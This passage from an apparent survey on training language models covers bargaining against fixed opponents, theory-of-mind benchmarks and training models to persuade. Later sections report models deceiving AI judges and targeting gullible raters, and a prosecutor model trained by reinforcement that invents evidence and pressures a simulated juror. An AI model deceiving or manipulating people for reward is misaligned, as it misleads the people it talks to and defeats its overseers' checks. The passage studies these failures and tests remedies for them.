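A model can also train against another model that never changes. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, where a buyer and a seller haggle over a single item. The buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. If these are $100 and $60, a deal creates a surplus of $40, and at a price of $90 the seller gets 75% of it. In about a third of the training scenarios, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so both should walk away.

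Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated selected negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then learned by reinforcement while negotiating against GPT-4.1, with the roles of buyer and seller assigned at random. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, plus up to 1.5 points for correctly formatted actions and consistent offers. Bergemann and colleagues kept the opponent fixed so that the task would stay the same during training. Like Lewis and colleagues, they also wanted to stop two learning models from developing odd habits together.

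The table shows some of their results against GPT-4.1.

| | Before training | After demonstrations | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer: share of surplus when it made a deal | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller: deals reached when one was possible | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller: deals made when it should have walked away | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Bergemann and colleagues sum up the first stage as "hold out for good terms" and the second as "close the deal". They blame the reward, which gave a surplus score of 0 both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so agreeing never scored worse than walking away.

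This explanation fits the 14B seller. After the demonstrations, it reached a deal in only 49.3% of cases, and sellers' shares were at most 68% at any price level, so it captured at most about 34% of the available surplus. It captured 38% before training and 40% after reinforcement, so closing more deals was a real improvement. The explanation fits the 8B buyer less well. After the demonstrations, the buyer reached a deal in 69.8% of cases and captured about 28% of the available surplus. After reinforcement, it could not have captured more than 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement therefore lowered one of the quantities it was supposed to raise, perhaps because the rest of the reward mattered more or because the training worked badly.

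Imitation also produced tougher bargainers here than reinforcement did, contrary to a common expectation. In Lewis and colleagues' work, the imitators gave in too easily and reinforcement made them tougher. The likely reasons for the difference are that DeepSeek-R1's negotiations were better examples than the ones Lewis and colleagues collected from paid workers, and that this reward made it safe to agree.

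### Checkable rewards with no other party

Training on checkable rewards, such as correct answers in mathematics, is separate from imitation, human feedback and self-play. Developers can combine such rewards with a game's score. Bergemann and colleagues did this by awarding points for correct formatting, and those points did not depend on GPT-4.1.

Papers sometimes use the phrase "verifiable reward" more loosely. Lyu and colleagues explain that when no fixed rule can check an answer, developers often use a language model to compare it with a reference answer. The reward then comes from an AI judge, which the model being trained can learn to deceive, even in mathematics.

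### Which distinctions survive

| Training | Source of the signal | Who else acts | How the payoffs relate | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero against hired players | Rules of Go | People | Opposed | None of the three |
| SPO | Raters' preferences | Nobody | Opposed between replies | Human feedback |
| Filtered self-play at bargaining | Points, which select the examples | A copy | Set by the designer | Self-play |
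| AI judges with a simulated user | The judges' scores | The simulated user | Only the assistant has a score | Human feedback at second hand |
| Haggling with GPT-4.1 | Share of surplus, plus checks | A different, fixed model | Partly opposed | None of the three |
| Mathematics with a checking program | Correct answers | Nobody | No second player | None of the three |

Imitation and reinforcement are the hardest to tell apart, because filtered self-play updates the model as imitation does but selects its training examples as reinforcement learning does. Classifying methods by the source of the training signal is more reliable. By that test, SPO isn't self-play, despite its name, and Byrnes's program doesn't count as human feedback even though it involves people. Who else takes part in the interaction matters separately from the signal, as Suh and colleagues showed by changing only the simulated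 user. The three regimes don't cover every method, and "reinforcement learning against other agents" is a better description than "self-play" when the other player is a person or an unrelated model.

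## Theory of mind: predicting people and acting on the prediction

Writers, raters and opponents all act on their beliefs, so imitation, human feedback and self-play each give a model some incentive to infer those beliefs. The incentive is weaker if an easier method would achieve the same loss, score or payoff. Its strength also depends on whether the skill is literal theory of mind (predicting others) or functional theory of mind (acting well on the prediction).

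### A test that separates predicting from acting

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a sensible player soon settles on paper. The models predicted almost perfectly that the opponent would play rock, but several kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

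Riemer and colleagues use this case to give the two kinds of theory of mind exact definitions. The loss for the literal kind is

D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

where the a's are the partner's actual moves over T rounds and the â's are the model's predictions. The function φ picks out what the researcher cares about, which may be the moves themselves or the beliefs and intentions behind them, and D measures the distance between the two. In these experiments it was simply the percentage of wrong predictions.

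The measure of the functional kind is regret:

Regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best strategy against this partner would have earned. Against a partner who always plays rock, the best strategy earns 1 point per round and an equal mixture of moves earns 0 on average, so that mixture has an average regret of 1 point per round.

To connect the two measures, Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret of a hypothetical player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If that regret is low and the model's actual regret is high, the model makes useful predictions but doesn't act on them.

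| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 per round when the prompt included the opponent's next move, so lack of a prediction was not the problem. At all three sizes of Llama 2, the chat version predicted slightly worse than the base model and played slightly better, though the differences in play were small compared with the margins of error. Riemer and colleagues find this intuitive, because post-training prepares a model to make decisions and takes it further from pure prediction.

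By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, played almost perfectly but predicted badly. It also played worse against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves respond to the model's own. Its regret then rose to 0.91 per round, compared with 0.22 for the simple program.

A model can have low regret without representing anybody's mind. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who repeats whatever move won last time would beat an opponent who always plays rock. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves, not the method.

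### Whether predicting text requires a model of minds

The argument that imitation teaches theory of mind has three steps:

1. The next token depends partly on what writers and their characters believe.
2. Some passages therefore continue differently only because somebody in them doesn't know something. Sally looks on the table if she missed the sandwich being moved, and under the couch if she saw it.
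3. A model that doesn't keep track of who knows what will give the wrong word too much probability in such passages, so training teaches it to keep track.

The weak point is the conclusion, which assumes that no simpler cue would work. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a false belief, and a surface cue, such as which place the text mentioned first, picks the right word 95% of the time. On such a token, a model that guesses between two words has a loss of 0.69, and a model that uses the cue has a loss of 0.20. Tracking beliefs could remove the remaining 0.20, but this would lower the average loss over all tokens by only 0.00002. A model trained on trillions of tokens can learn from gains this small, but it will probably learn the cue first.

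Some tests of theory of mind contain cues that let a simple rule answer most of the questions. Hi-ToM is a set of template-written stories in which characters enter rooms, move objects and leave. Its hardest questions are fourth-order: they ask where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the object is. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that naming the place where the object was when the first character in the chain left the room correctly answers 95% of all the questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. This rule ignores the other characters' beliefs. Ordinary writing is messier than Hi-ToM, so no single rule would work as well on it, but a large model can learn many rules that each work in some cases.

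### Whether pleasing a judge requires a model of the judge

A judge's score depends on what the judge knows and wants. A ten-year-old who asks why the sky is blue needs a different answer from a physics student, and the wording of the question usually gives some clue about who is asking. A model that uses this clue to fit its answer to the reader will score higher on average, so training should reinforce its use. Hu and colleagues describe a study that compared 11 language models with children aged 7 to 10. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions could outperform the children, and the researchers similarly suggested that this may be because such training rewards cooperative communication.

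But a model can please judges without representing what each one wants. Suppose that 70% of judges prefer a long answer and 30% a short one. A model that always writes long answers pleases 70% of them. If it guessed each judge's preference from the prompt and was right 80% of the time, it would please 80%. If it was right less than 70% of the time, it would do better to write long answers for everyone.

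The usual training setup further reduces the model's need to predict individual people. The rater is often not the person who wrote the prompt, and one reward model represents all the raters, so the model has to satisfy only a single fixed set of preferences. The invented details and diligent-looking refusals that Wang and colleagues observed were general habits suited to those preferences. The need is greater when users rate the responses themselves, because users differ, and models trained that way have learned to single out the gullible ones.

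### Whether winning requires a model of the opponent

Self-play seems more likely than imitation or human feedback to teach theory of mind, because a model that wrongly predicts another player's move in a game directly loses points. That move depends on the other player's information, goals and expectations, and a model that anticipates it can choose a better reply. In self-play the other player is learning too, so sooner or later an opponent will exploit any fixed habit.

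Equilibrium play requires no knowledge of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with a probability of one third will average 0 points against anyone, so no opponent can exploit the strategy. Self-play training in two-player zero-sum games typically aims at such strategies. However, the equilibrium player also averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, when always playing paper would win a point per round. Riemer and colleagues point out that equilibrium play protects against the worst possible opponent, whereas theory of mind helps against the actual one. They accept that equilibrium is the right goal when all the players are AI systems in a closed setting, but people seldom play that way.

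Outside zero-sum games, equilibrium play is less of a substitute for predicting the other player, because there may be several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so each has to predict which side the other will choose.

Self-play also lets a model avoid this problem, because its opponent is a copy of itself. The model can predict the copy by computing what it would do in the same position. This may be a legitimate method, since Hu and colleagues mention simulation through one's own decision-making as one proposed account of how people understand each other. The method works as long as the other player is similar to the model. A copy differs only in its role, its private information and any character the designer assigns it, so self-play gives little practice with people who think differently.

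### Base models predict people better in long games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and "aligned" versions from the same developers predicted what people actually did. The aligned versions had been through post-training, typically fine-tuning on demonstrations followed by training on human preferences.

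The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split money that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profited from every sale told a buyer over 20 rounds whether products were good. In the negotiation game, players negotiated the price of a single item. In the repeated matrix games, they played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game in which the players preferred different outcomes. The participants played against language models or strategies derived from one, though they weren't told this for certain.

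For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. If it assigned 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject", its prediction was a 60% chance of acceptance. They calculated the correlation between these predictions and the real decisions, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They excluded pairs of models if either assigned too little probability to valid answers or if both predicted poorly.

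| Setting | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 comparisons to 22 in the multi-round games, but aligned models won by about four to one in one-shot games. The bargaining game showed the same reversal, with aligned models winning 61 to 32 on first-round decisions and base models winning 82 to 4 on later ones.

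The base models' advantage did not depend on the prompt format. Aligned models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks who is speaking, and base models receive plain text. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, which the base models had never trained on. They also won, by 105 to 3, when Shapira and colleagues explicitly told the models to predict what a human would do in the bargaining and negotiation games. This instruction tested whether the aligned models had done worse because they were answering for themselves instead of predicting a person.

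Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches a model what people endorse rather than what they do. In one-shot games, what people endorse is often close to what they do. People's choices correlated at 0.62 with game theory's equilibrium predictions, and aligned models' predictions were also closer to equilibrium than base models' were (0.41 compared with 0.28). After several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, which raters seldom approve of.

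The solution to the human-feedback objective shows how this could happen. Suppose a base model assigns a 30% probability to a person accepting a stingy second offer after an insulting first one. If raters score acceptance 0.2 points higher than refusal, and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of acceptance by exp(2), or about 7.4. The trained model then assigns acceptance a probability of 76%, even though most people refuse such an offer.

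A general bias towards agreement can't be the whole explanation, though. A constant error doesn't affect correlation, so a model that overestimated every chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points would score as well as one that got them all right. The aligned models must have been worse at telling which histories lead people to refuse. Raters' preference for conciliation could still explain this if it is strongest after a provocation, when people are least conciliatory.

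The comparison also doesn't isolate human feedback, since the aligned models had usually learned from demonstrations as well. All the models had to answer immediately, and an aligned model might predict better if it could first reason about the history. Still, the result was consistent across 23 model families, which is good evidence that imitating human text teaches a model things about people that later training can obscure. Shapira and colleagues doubt that post-training destroys this knowledge, because a model that had forgotten it should have done worse in the one-shot games too.

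### Demonstrations and reinforcement on belief tests

Questions about false beliefs have right answers, so researchers can also train models on them with checkable rewards. They can then compare imitation with reinforcement learning on the same questions.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on combinations of three question sets, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Scores on those sets rose steeply. On FANToM, for example, accuracy went from 27% to 91.5%. On a different set, OpenToM, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model.

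On Hi-ToM, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 66% on first-order questions to 34% on fourth-order ones, as one would expect if deeper nesting is harder. After training on first- to third-order questions, accuracy instead rose with each question's order, from 73% on first-order questions to 94% on fourth-order ones. Sarangi and Salam took this as a sign that the model had learned statistical patterns in the dataset.

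The shortcut Zhong and colleagues found in Hi-ToM probably explains the pattern, since it works best on the deepest questions. They audited eight datasets by asking a language model to suggest shortcuts. They then turned each suggestion into a simple program and ran it on questions the model had not seen. A shortcut counted if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked for giveaways such as the length of the right answer. Four of the eight datasets failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training.

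Zhong and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on datasets that had passed. The results on OpenToM were:

| Training | All questions | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 51% | 46% |
| Demonstrations | 83% | 95% | 77% |
| Reinforcement, answer only | 79% | 93% | 79% |
| Reinforcement, with written reasoning | 89% | 95% | 88% |

Reinforcement with written reasoning did best, and its lead over demonstrations was largest on second-order questions. When Zhong and colleagues changed a word or two to flip the right answer, for example by turning "like" into "dislike", its accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, while accuracy after demonstrations fell from 83% to 66%.

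The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhong and colleagues even reproduced the failure when they trained on ExploreToM, which lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM from 44% to 35%. With better training data, a little of the skill carried over to other datasets. A model trained with reinforcement learning on OpenToM scored 70% on a set of conversations called ToMATO, compared with 68% without training and 57% after training on demonstrations. Its accuracy on ExploreToM rose by 9 points, but this is weaker evidence because ExploreToM contains shortcuts.

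The results also don't establish that reinforcement beats imitation, because the best reinforcement method let the model practise reasoning before answering, while the demonstrations contained only final answers. Without written reasoning, reinforcement scored lower overall than training on demonstrations. A model trained to imitate good examples of reasoning might do as well as the best model here.

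### Whether training in reasoning helps

Developers now train many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, by rewarding correct solutions in subjects where they can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. Two studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about whether this helps with theory of mind.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on three benchmarks. The reasoning models did better in every pairing on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states, and worse in every pairing on ToMATO. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed, and more reasoning lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 on that benchmark from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest. Reasoning models improved when Gong and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options,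 apparently because they had been comparing the options with the story instead of working out an answer.

The test conditions may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens where they could. On Hi-ToM, the errors of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. An English token averages four or five characters, so the limit would fall at roughly that length, and some of these errors may have been unfinished answers. Consistent with this, a small Qwen3 model's score on Hi-ToM rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Hi-ToM's shortcut, which lets a model do well without following anyone's beliefs, is another reason not to rely on the benchmark.

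De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used Sally–Anne tests, stories involving sarcasm or double bluff, and new versions of the small alterations that Ullman had used to make earlier models fail. Reasoning models handled changes to the wording and the task consistently better. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the correct solution, not that they have gained a new form of theory of mind. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is loose, because Claude was the only model in which they could switch reasoning off and keep everything else the same.

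The studies also measured different things. Two models can have the same average score, yet one may lose fewer points when someone alters the story. The word-flipping experiment by Zhong and colleagues supports de Haan and colleagues on this point, and it used training data without known shortcuts. Reasoning probably makes a model's answers about beliefs more dependable, as long as the model has room to finish reasoning.

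### Better play without better beliefs

The models that mixed their moves against an opponent that always played rock are now old. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and 184 people play rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels of sophistication. The simplest program did no recursive reasoning, and the most advanced reasoned about what its opponent expected it to do. GPT-5 earned more than people at every level. As the programs became more sophisticated, people's scores fell and GPT-5's rose. However, people had only three seconds per move, and GPT-5 received the game's history in its prompt.

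Sohail and colleagues also used an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to check. The employer was a program that tried to anticipate the employee. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Three weaker models earned much less, but all three improved when prompted to predict the employer's choice before each move.

Earnings sometimes rose without better predictions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the employer's choices less accurately than a coin toss, yet its earnings rose by more than half. It may have become harder to predict. Without the extra prompt, some models hardly varied their choices (DeepSeek's model chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds), and across the groups, those that switched more often earned more. Varying its moves helps a player against an opponent that exploits habits, even if the player can't tell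 what the opponent is thinking.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, designed an experiment that can distinguish between these explanations. In the hide-and-seek game they use, two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The opponents are programs with explicit beliefs about the other player, so the researchers can compare a model's estimate of those beliefs with the actual beliefs.

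Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations of good moves. Against the most sophisticated program in the training set, the model's average result over 50 rounds improved from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. This large gain is weak evidence of social skill, because a player who tossed a coin would average 0. The program had exploited the model before fine-tuning, and training brought the model roughly to that level. In a test on recorded games, a model fine-tuned on demonstrations in a longer format still gave less accurate probabilities for the opponent's next action than a constant guess of 50%.

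Reinforcement training had mixed results too. One model averaged 38 points as the seeker against a program that repeated its move after a win and changed it after a loss. The model averaged only 1 point against the sophisticated program and lost 8.6 points to GPT-5.4. Xie and colleagues had no matching results from before the training, so it is unclear how much of this the training caused. In another run, they rewarded the model for accurate probabilities. Its answers became internally consistent more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts on new games were still worse than the constant guess.

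GPT-5.4 had a different weakness from older models like Llama 2, which failed to act on correct predictions of what an opponent would do. GPT-5.4 could act on a correct estimate of its opponent's belief but often couldn't infer that belief from the history. In 54 decisions from recorded games, it chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate, and 96.3% of the time when Xie and colleagues gave it the correct belief. The task is simple, and Xie and colleagues point out that an easy rule would turn the supplied belief into the right move.

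### Theory of mind after self-play

Tests of theory of mind after self-play are rarer than tests of how well the trained models play. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes one of the more direct attempts, in which a model with three billion parameters played both sides of a bargaining game and of Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. At the start of each game, each player received a secret persona that affected its style of play. There were three possible personas in bargaining and four in poker. Before each move, the model had to guess the other player's persona and then choose an action based on that guess.

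Training alternated between the guesses and the actions. The reward for an action came mainly from the game. The reward for a guess was the logarithm of the probability of what happened next, assuming the guess was right. For example, if a stubborn opponent would reject an offer with probability 0.5 and an accommodating one with probability 0.1, then when the opponent rejects it, guessing "stubborn" earns −0.69 and guessing "accommodating" earns −2.30. The model can therefore learn to recognise personas without being told the opponent's actual persona.

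The model supplied the probabilities itself, since it could stand in for an opponent that was a copy of it. The method therefore relied on self-prediction, which is also a reason to doubt that self-play teaches theory of mind.

Guesses about the persona became more accurate during training in both games. To test whether the guesses affected play, the researchers replaced them with random personas or with the true ones. The table shows the trained model's average reward against an opponent without this training.

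| Persona given to the model | Bargaining, first role | Bargaining, second role | Poker, first role | Poker, second role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| The model's own guess | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The true persona | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The model's own guesses beat random ones in all four cases, though only slightly for the second role in bargaining. This is better evidence of functional theory of mind than a high score alone, because only the belief changed. But the model only had to recognise a few styles that the designers had written, which is much easier than understanding a stranger, and all its opponents in the evaluation were versions of the same small model with different prompts or training.

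The researchers also trained a version that still guessed the persona before each move but learned only from the reward for its actions. Its average reward was 0.20 in bargaining and 0.03 in poker, compared with 0.32 and 0.09 for the version also rewarded for good guesses. Better guesses about its opponent would have earned the model more points, but it did not learn to make them from the points alone, at least in about 120 rounds of training.

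## Persuasion as the trained task

A model that can predict what people believe may also be able to change their beliefs. Models can become persuasive as a by-product of training for something else, such as approval, but researchers have also trained some models specifically to persuade. They have used examples of successful persuasion for models to imitate, scores for how far a listener's opinion moved, and games that players win by persuading others.

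### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to stop smoking. The doctor might explain the measured risks, play on the patient's shame, or invent a test result. Each method might raise the patient's belief that stopping is worth the effort from 0.3 to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measure how well persuasion works by this change alone:

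J = μ_T − μ₀

Here μ₀ is the listener's belief before the conversation and μ_T is the belief after T messages. J is 0.4 whichever method the doctor uses.

Explaining the risks is rational persuasion because it relies on reasons and evidence. Playing on shame is manipulation, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Inventing a result is deception. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), researchers broadly agree that deception requires an intention to make somebody believe something the deceiver thinks is false. An honest mistake is therefore not deception, but a true statement can be if it is meant to mislead.

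*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation, while other authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. The broader definition suits experiments on models because they usually measure only the change in opinion. Intention is hard to establish in a model, so researchers mostly count false statements instead, though a high count may reflect ignorance as well as deceit.

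### Persuasive skill from imitation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

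A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41% further than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Some of the models had learned only by imitation. Hackenburg and colleagues took open base models of many sizes and fine-tuned them on 100,000 ordinary chat dialogues, none of them chosen for persuasiveness. Even the version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, moved opinions by about 6 points. Among the models with this training, each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the base model added 1.83 points. Imitation therefore passes on a good deal of persuasive ability, which a one-line instruction can put to use. It also passes on a tendency to make things up, since about 30% of the small Llama's claims were inaccurate. Larger models trained this way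 were more accurate. (The chat dialogues came from ChatGPT, so some of these habits may derive indirectly from human feedback.)

The researchers then picked about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment and trained two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, to imitate them. This increased persuasiveness by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that a dialogue can succeed because the listener was easy to persuade. Somebody with weak views on rail fares may move 40 points after a mediocre argument, while a committed opponent may move 2 points after an excellent one. Choosing the dialogues with the largest shifts therefore partly selects for such listeners, and the model copies whatever it happened to say to them. Imitation also gives the argument that changed the listener's mind no more weight than the greeting.

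### Selecting replies by predicted belief change

The same experiment tested a second signal, a reward model for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a listener's opinion would change. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points. It raised the small Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

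The gain was smaller for commercial models, at 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies to a given message vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

The result favours a score for belief change over a collection of good examples, but it doesn't test reinforcement learning, because the reward model only selected replies and the Llama model's parameters stayed the same. Picking the best of 12 can multiply the probability of any reply by at most 12, so a reply that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts would appear at most 12 times in 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can turn a rare reply into the usual one. The comparison is also uneven, because the reward model was trained on about six times as many conversations and was a much stronger model than the small Llama.

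The table compares the main influences on persuasion, in percentage points, with what happened to the share of accurate claims.

| Change | Effect on opinions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful dialogues (Llama) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Selection by the reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Ten times more training computation | +1.59 | Higher if later training is the same |
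| Personalization | +0.43 | Not compared here |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | Lower in the most persuasive models |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The last row compares two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believe are the same size, so the difference probably comes from OpenAI's post-training. The difference is larger than the 3.19 points they predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. Among commercial models in general, size had no reliable effect.

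Personalization had surprisingly little effect on persuasion. The researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons, in some conditions added details such as age and political party, and trained some models on such data. No method increased persuasion by more than 1 point. A model can apparently persuade people well without knowing much about them individually, just as it can please most judges with a single style.

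Giving more information made the model more persuasive. Of eight sets of instructions, the most effective told the model to present facts and evidence. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change.

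Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions called for facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

It doesn't follow that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use facts. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they controlled for the total number of claims. Falsehoods may accumulate when a model makes more claims than it has good evidence for. The test with fabricated information was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of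 inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Reinforcement learning on a listener's beliefs

Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a game built from 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The model plays the prosecutor, has a fixed list of evidence, and sends three messages to a juror, played by a larger language model. After each message, the juror reports a probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward is the total change in this probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The juror is therefore both the conversation partner and the evaluator, and its ratings simulate human feedback.

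The researchers trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters for 100 steps. Against a stubborn juror, who starts at 0.1, the smaller model's average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. The model invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six afterwards. It also pressed the juror harder, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

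The fixed list of evidence may explain why the inventions rose so steeply. In the political conversations, a model could add facts from its general knowledge. A prosecutor with a short list soon runs out and can then add evidence only by making it up, which would help if more evidence persuades better. Across 8,800 games, misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction. Logical argument was also associated with conviction, so a model could earn the reward honestly, but the reward did not favour honest tactics over dishonest ones.

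Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate. When the researchers showed the models claims that the models had invented, later versions accepted more of the same claims as true than earlier versions did. Training had therefore made the models worse at recognising fabrications as well as more inclined to produce them. The models also made more mistakes when acting as prosecutor than when answering a neutral question.

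The researchers then tried several remedies:

- They first fine-tuned the models on 614 games without any misaligned tactics, meaning tactics that distort the facts or coerce the listener. With demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, this lowered the smaller model's use of such tactics by 45%. The effect faded during reinforcement learning, because the reward had not changed.
- They trained the models to detect fabrications. Detection became almost perfect, but the models used about as many misaligned tactics as before.
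- They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic in a game. Three of them would cost 0.9, as much as a complete change of mind could earn. This cut their use by more than half, but the smaller model's persuasive effect then grew by only 27%, compared with about 76% in the original training.

The second result resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. A model may recognise a false claim when asked about it and still make such claims when doing so earns a reward.

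All the listeners here were simulated, and real listeners might be either more or less suspicious. The same model served as the juror and as the auditor that counted the fabrications, so as a juror it apparently accepted claims that it could identify as fabrications when it checked them against the evidence.

A reward for changing minds can also be much more detailed. In Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, a simulated listener has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure. After each turn, the researchers put three yes-or-no questions to the listener in a separate copy of the conversation. One asks whether the persuader has shown genuine understanding of the listener's worries. For each question, they subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and B is the average of the three differences.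 The reward for turn t is

rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

If B rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the persuader receives a reward of 0.3. These rewards add up to half the total change in B, so a longer conversation doesn't increase their total unless the listener ends up more favourable. A further reward depends on the final decision and on a judge's opinion of the whole conversation.

A four-billion-parameter model trained this way won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward reached 35.8%, and the best untrained model, from a group that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. The trained model had practised on the same listener model used in the test, so its lead over the commercial models may partly reflect familiarity. The three questions don't measure whether the persuader's statements are true.

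### Competing for an audience's choice

In many markets, a message has to be more attractive than a competitor's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

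For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each read both messages and chose one. The simpler method trained the model to imitate the message the majority preferred. The other method, "text feedback", also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought about the messages.

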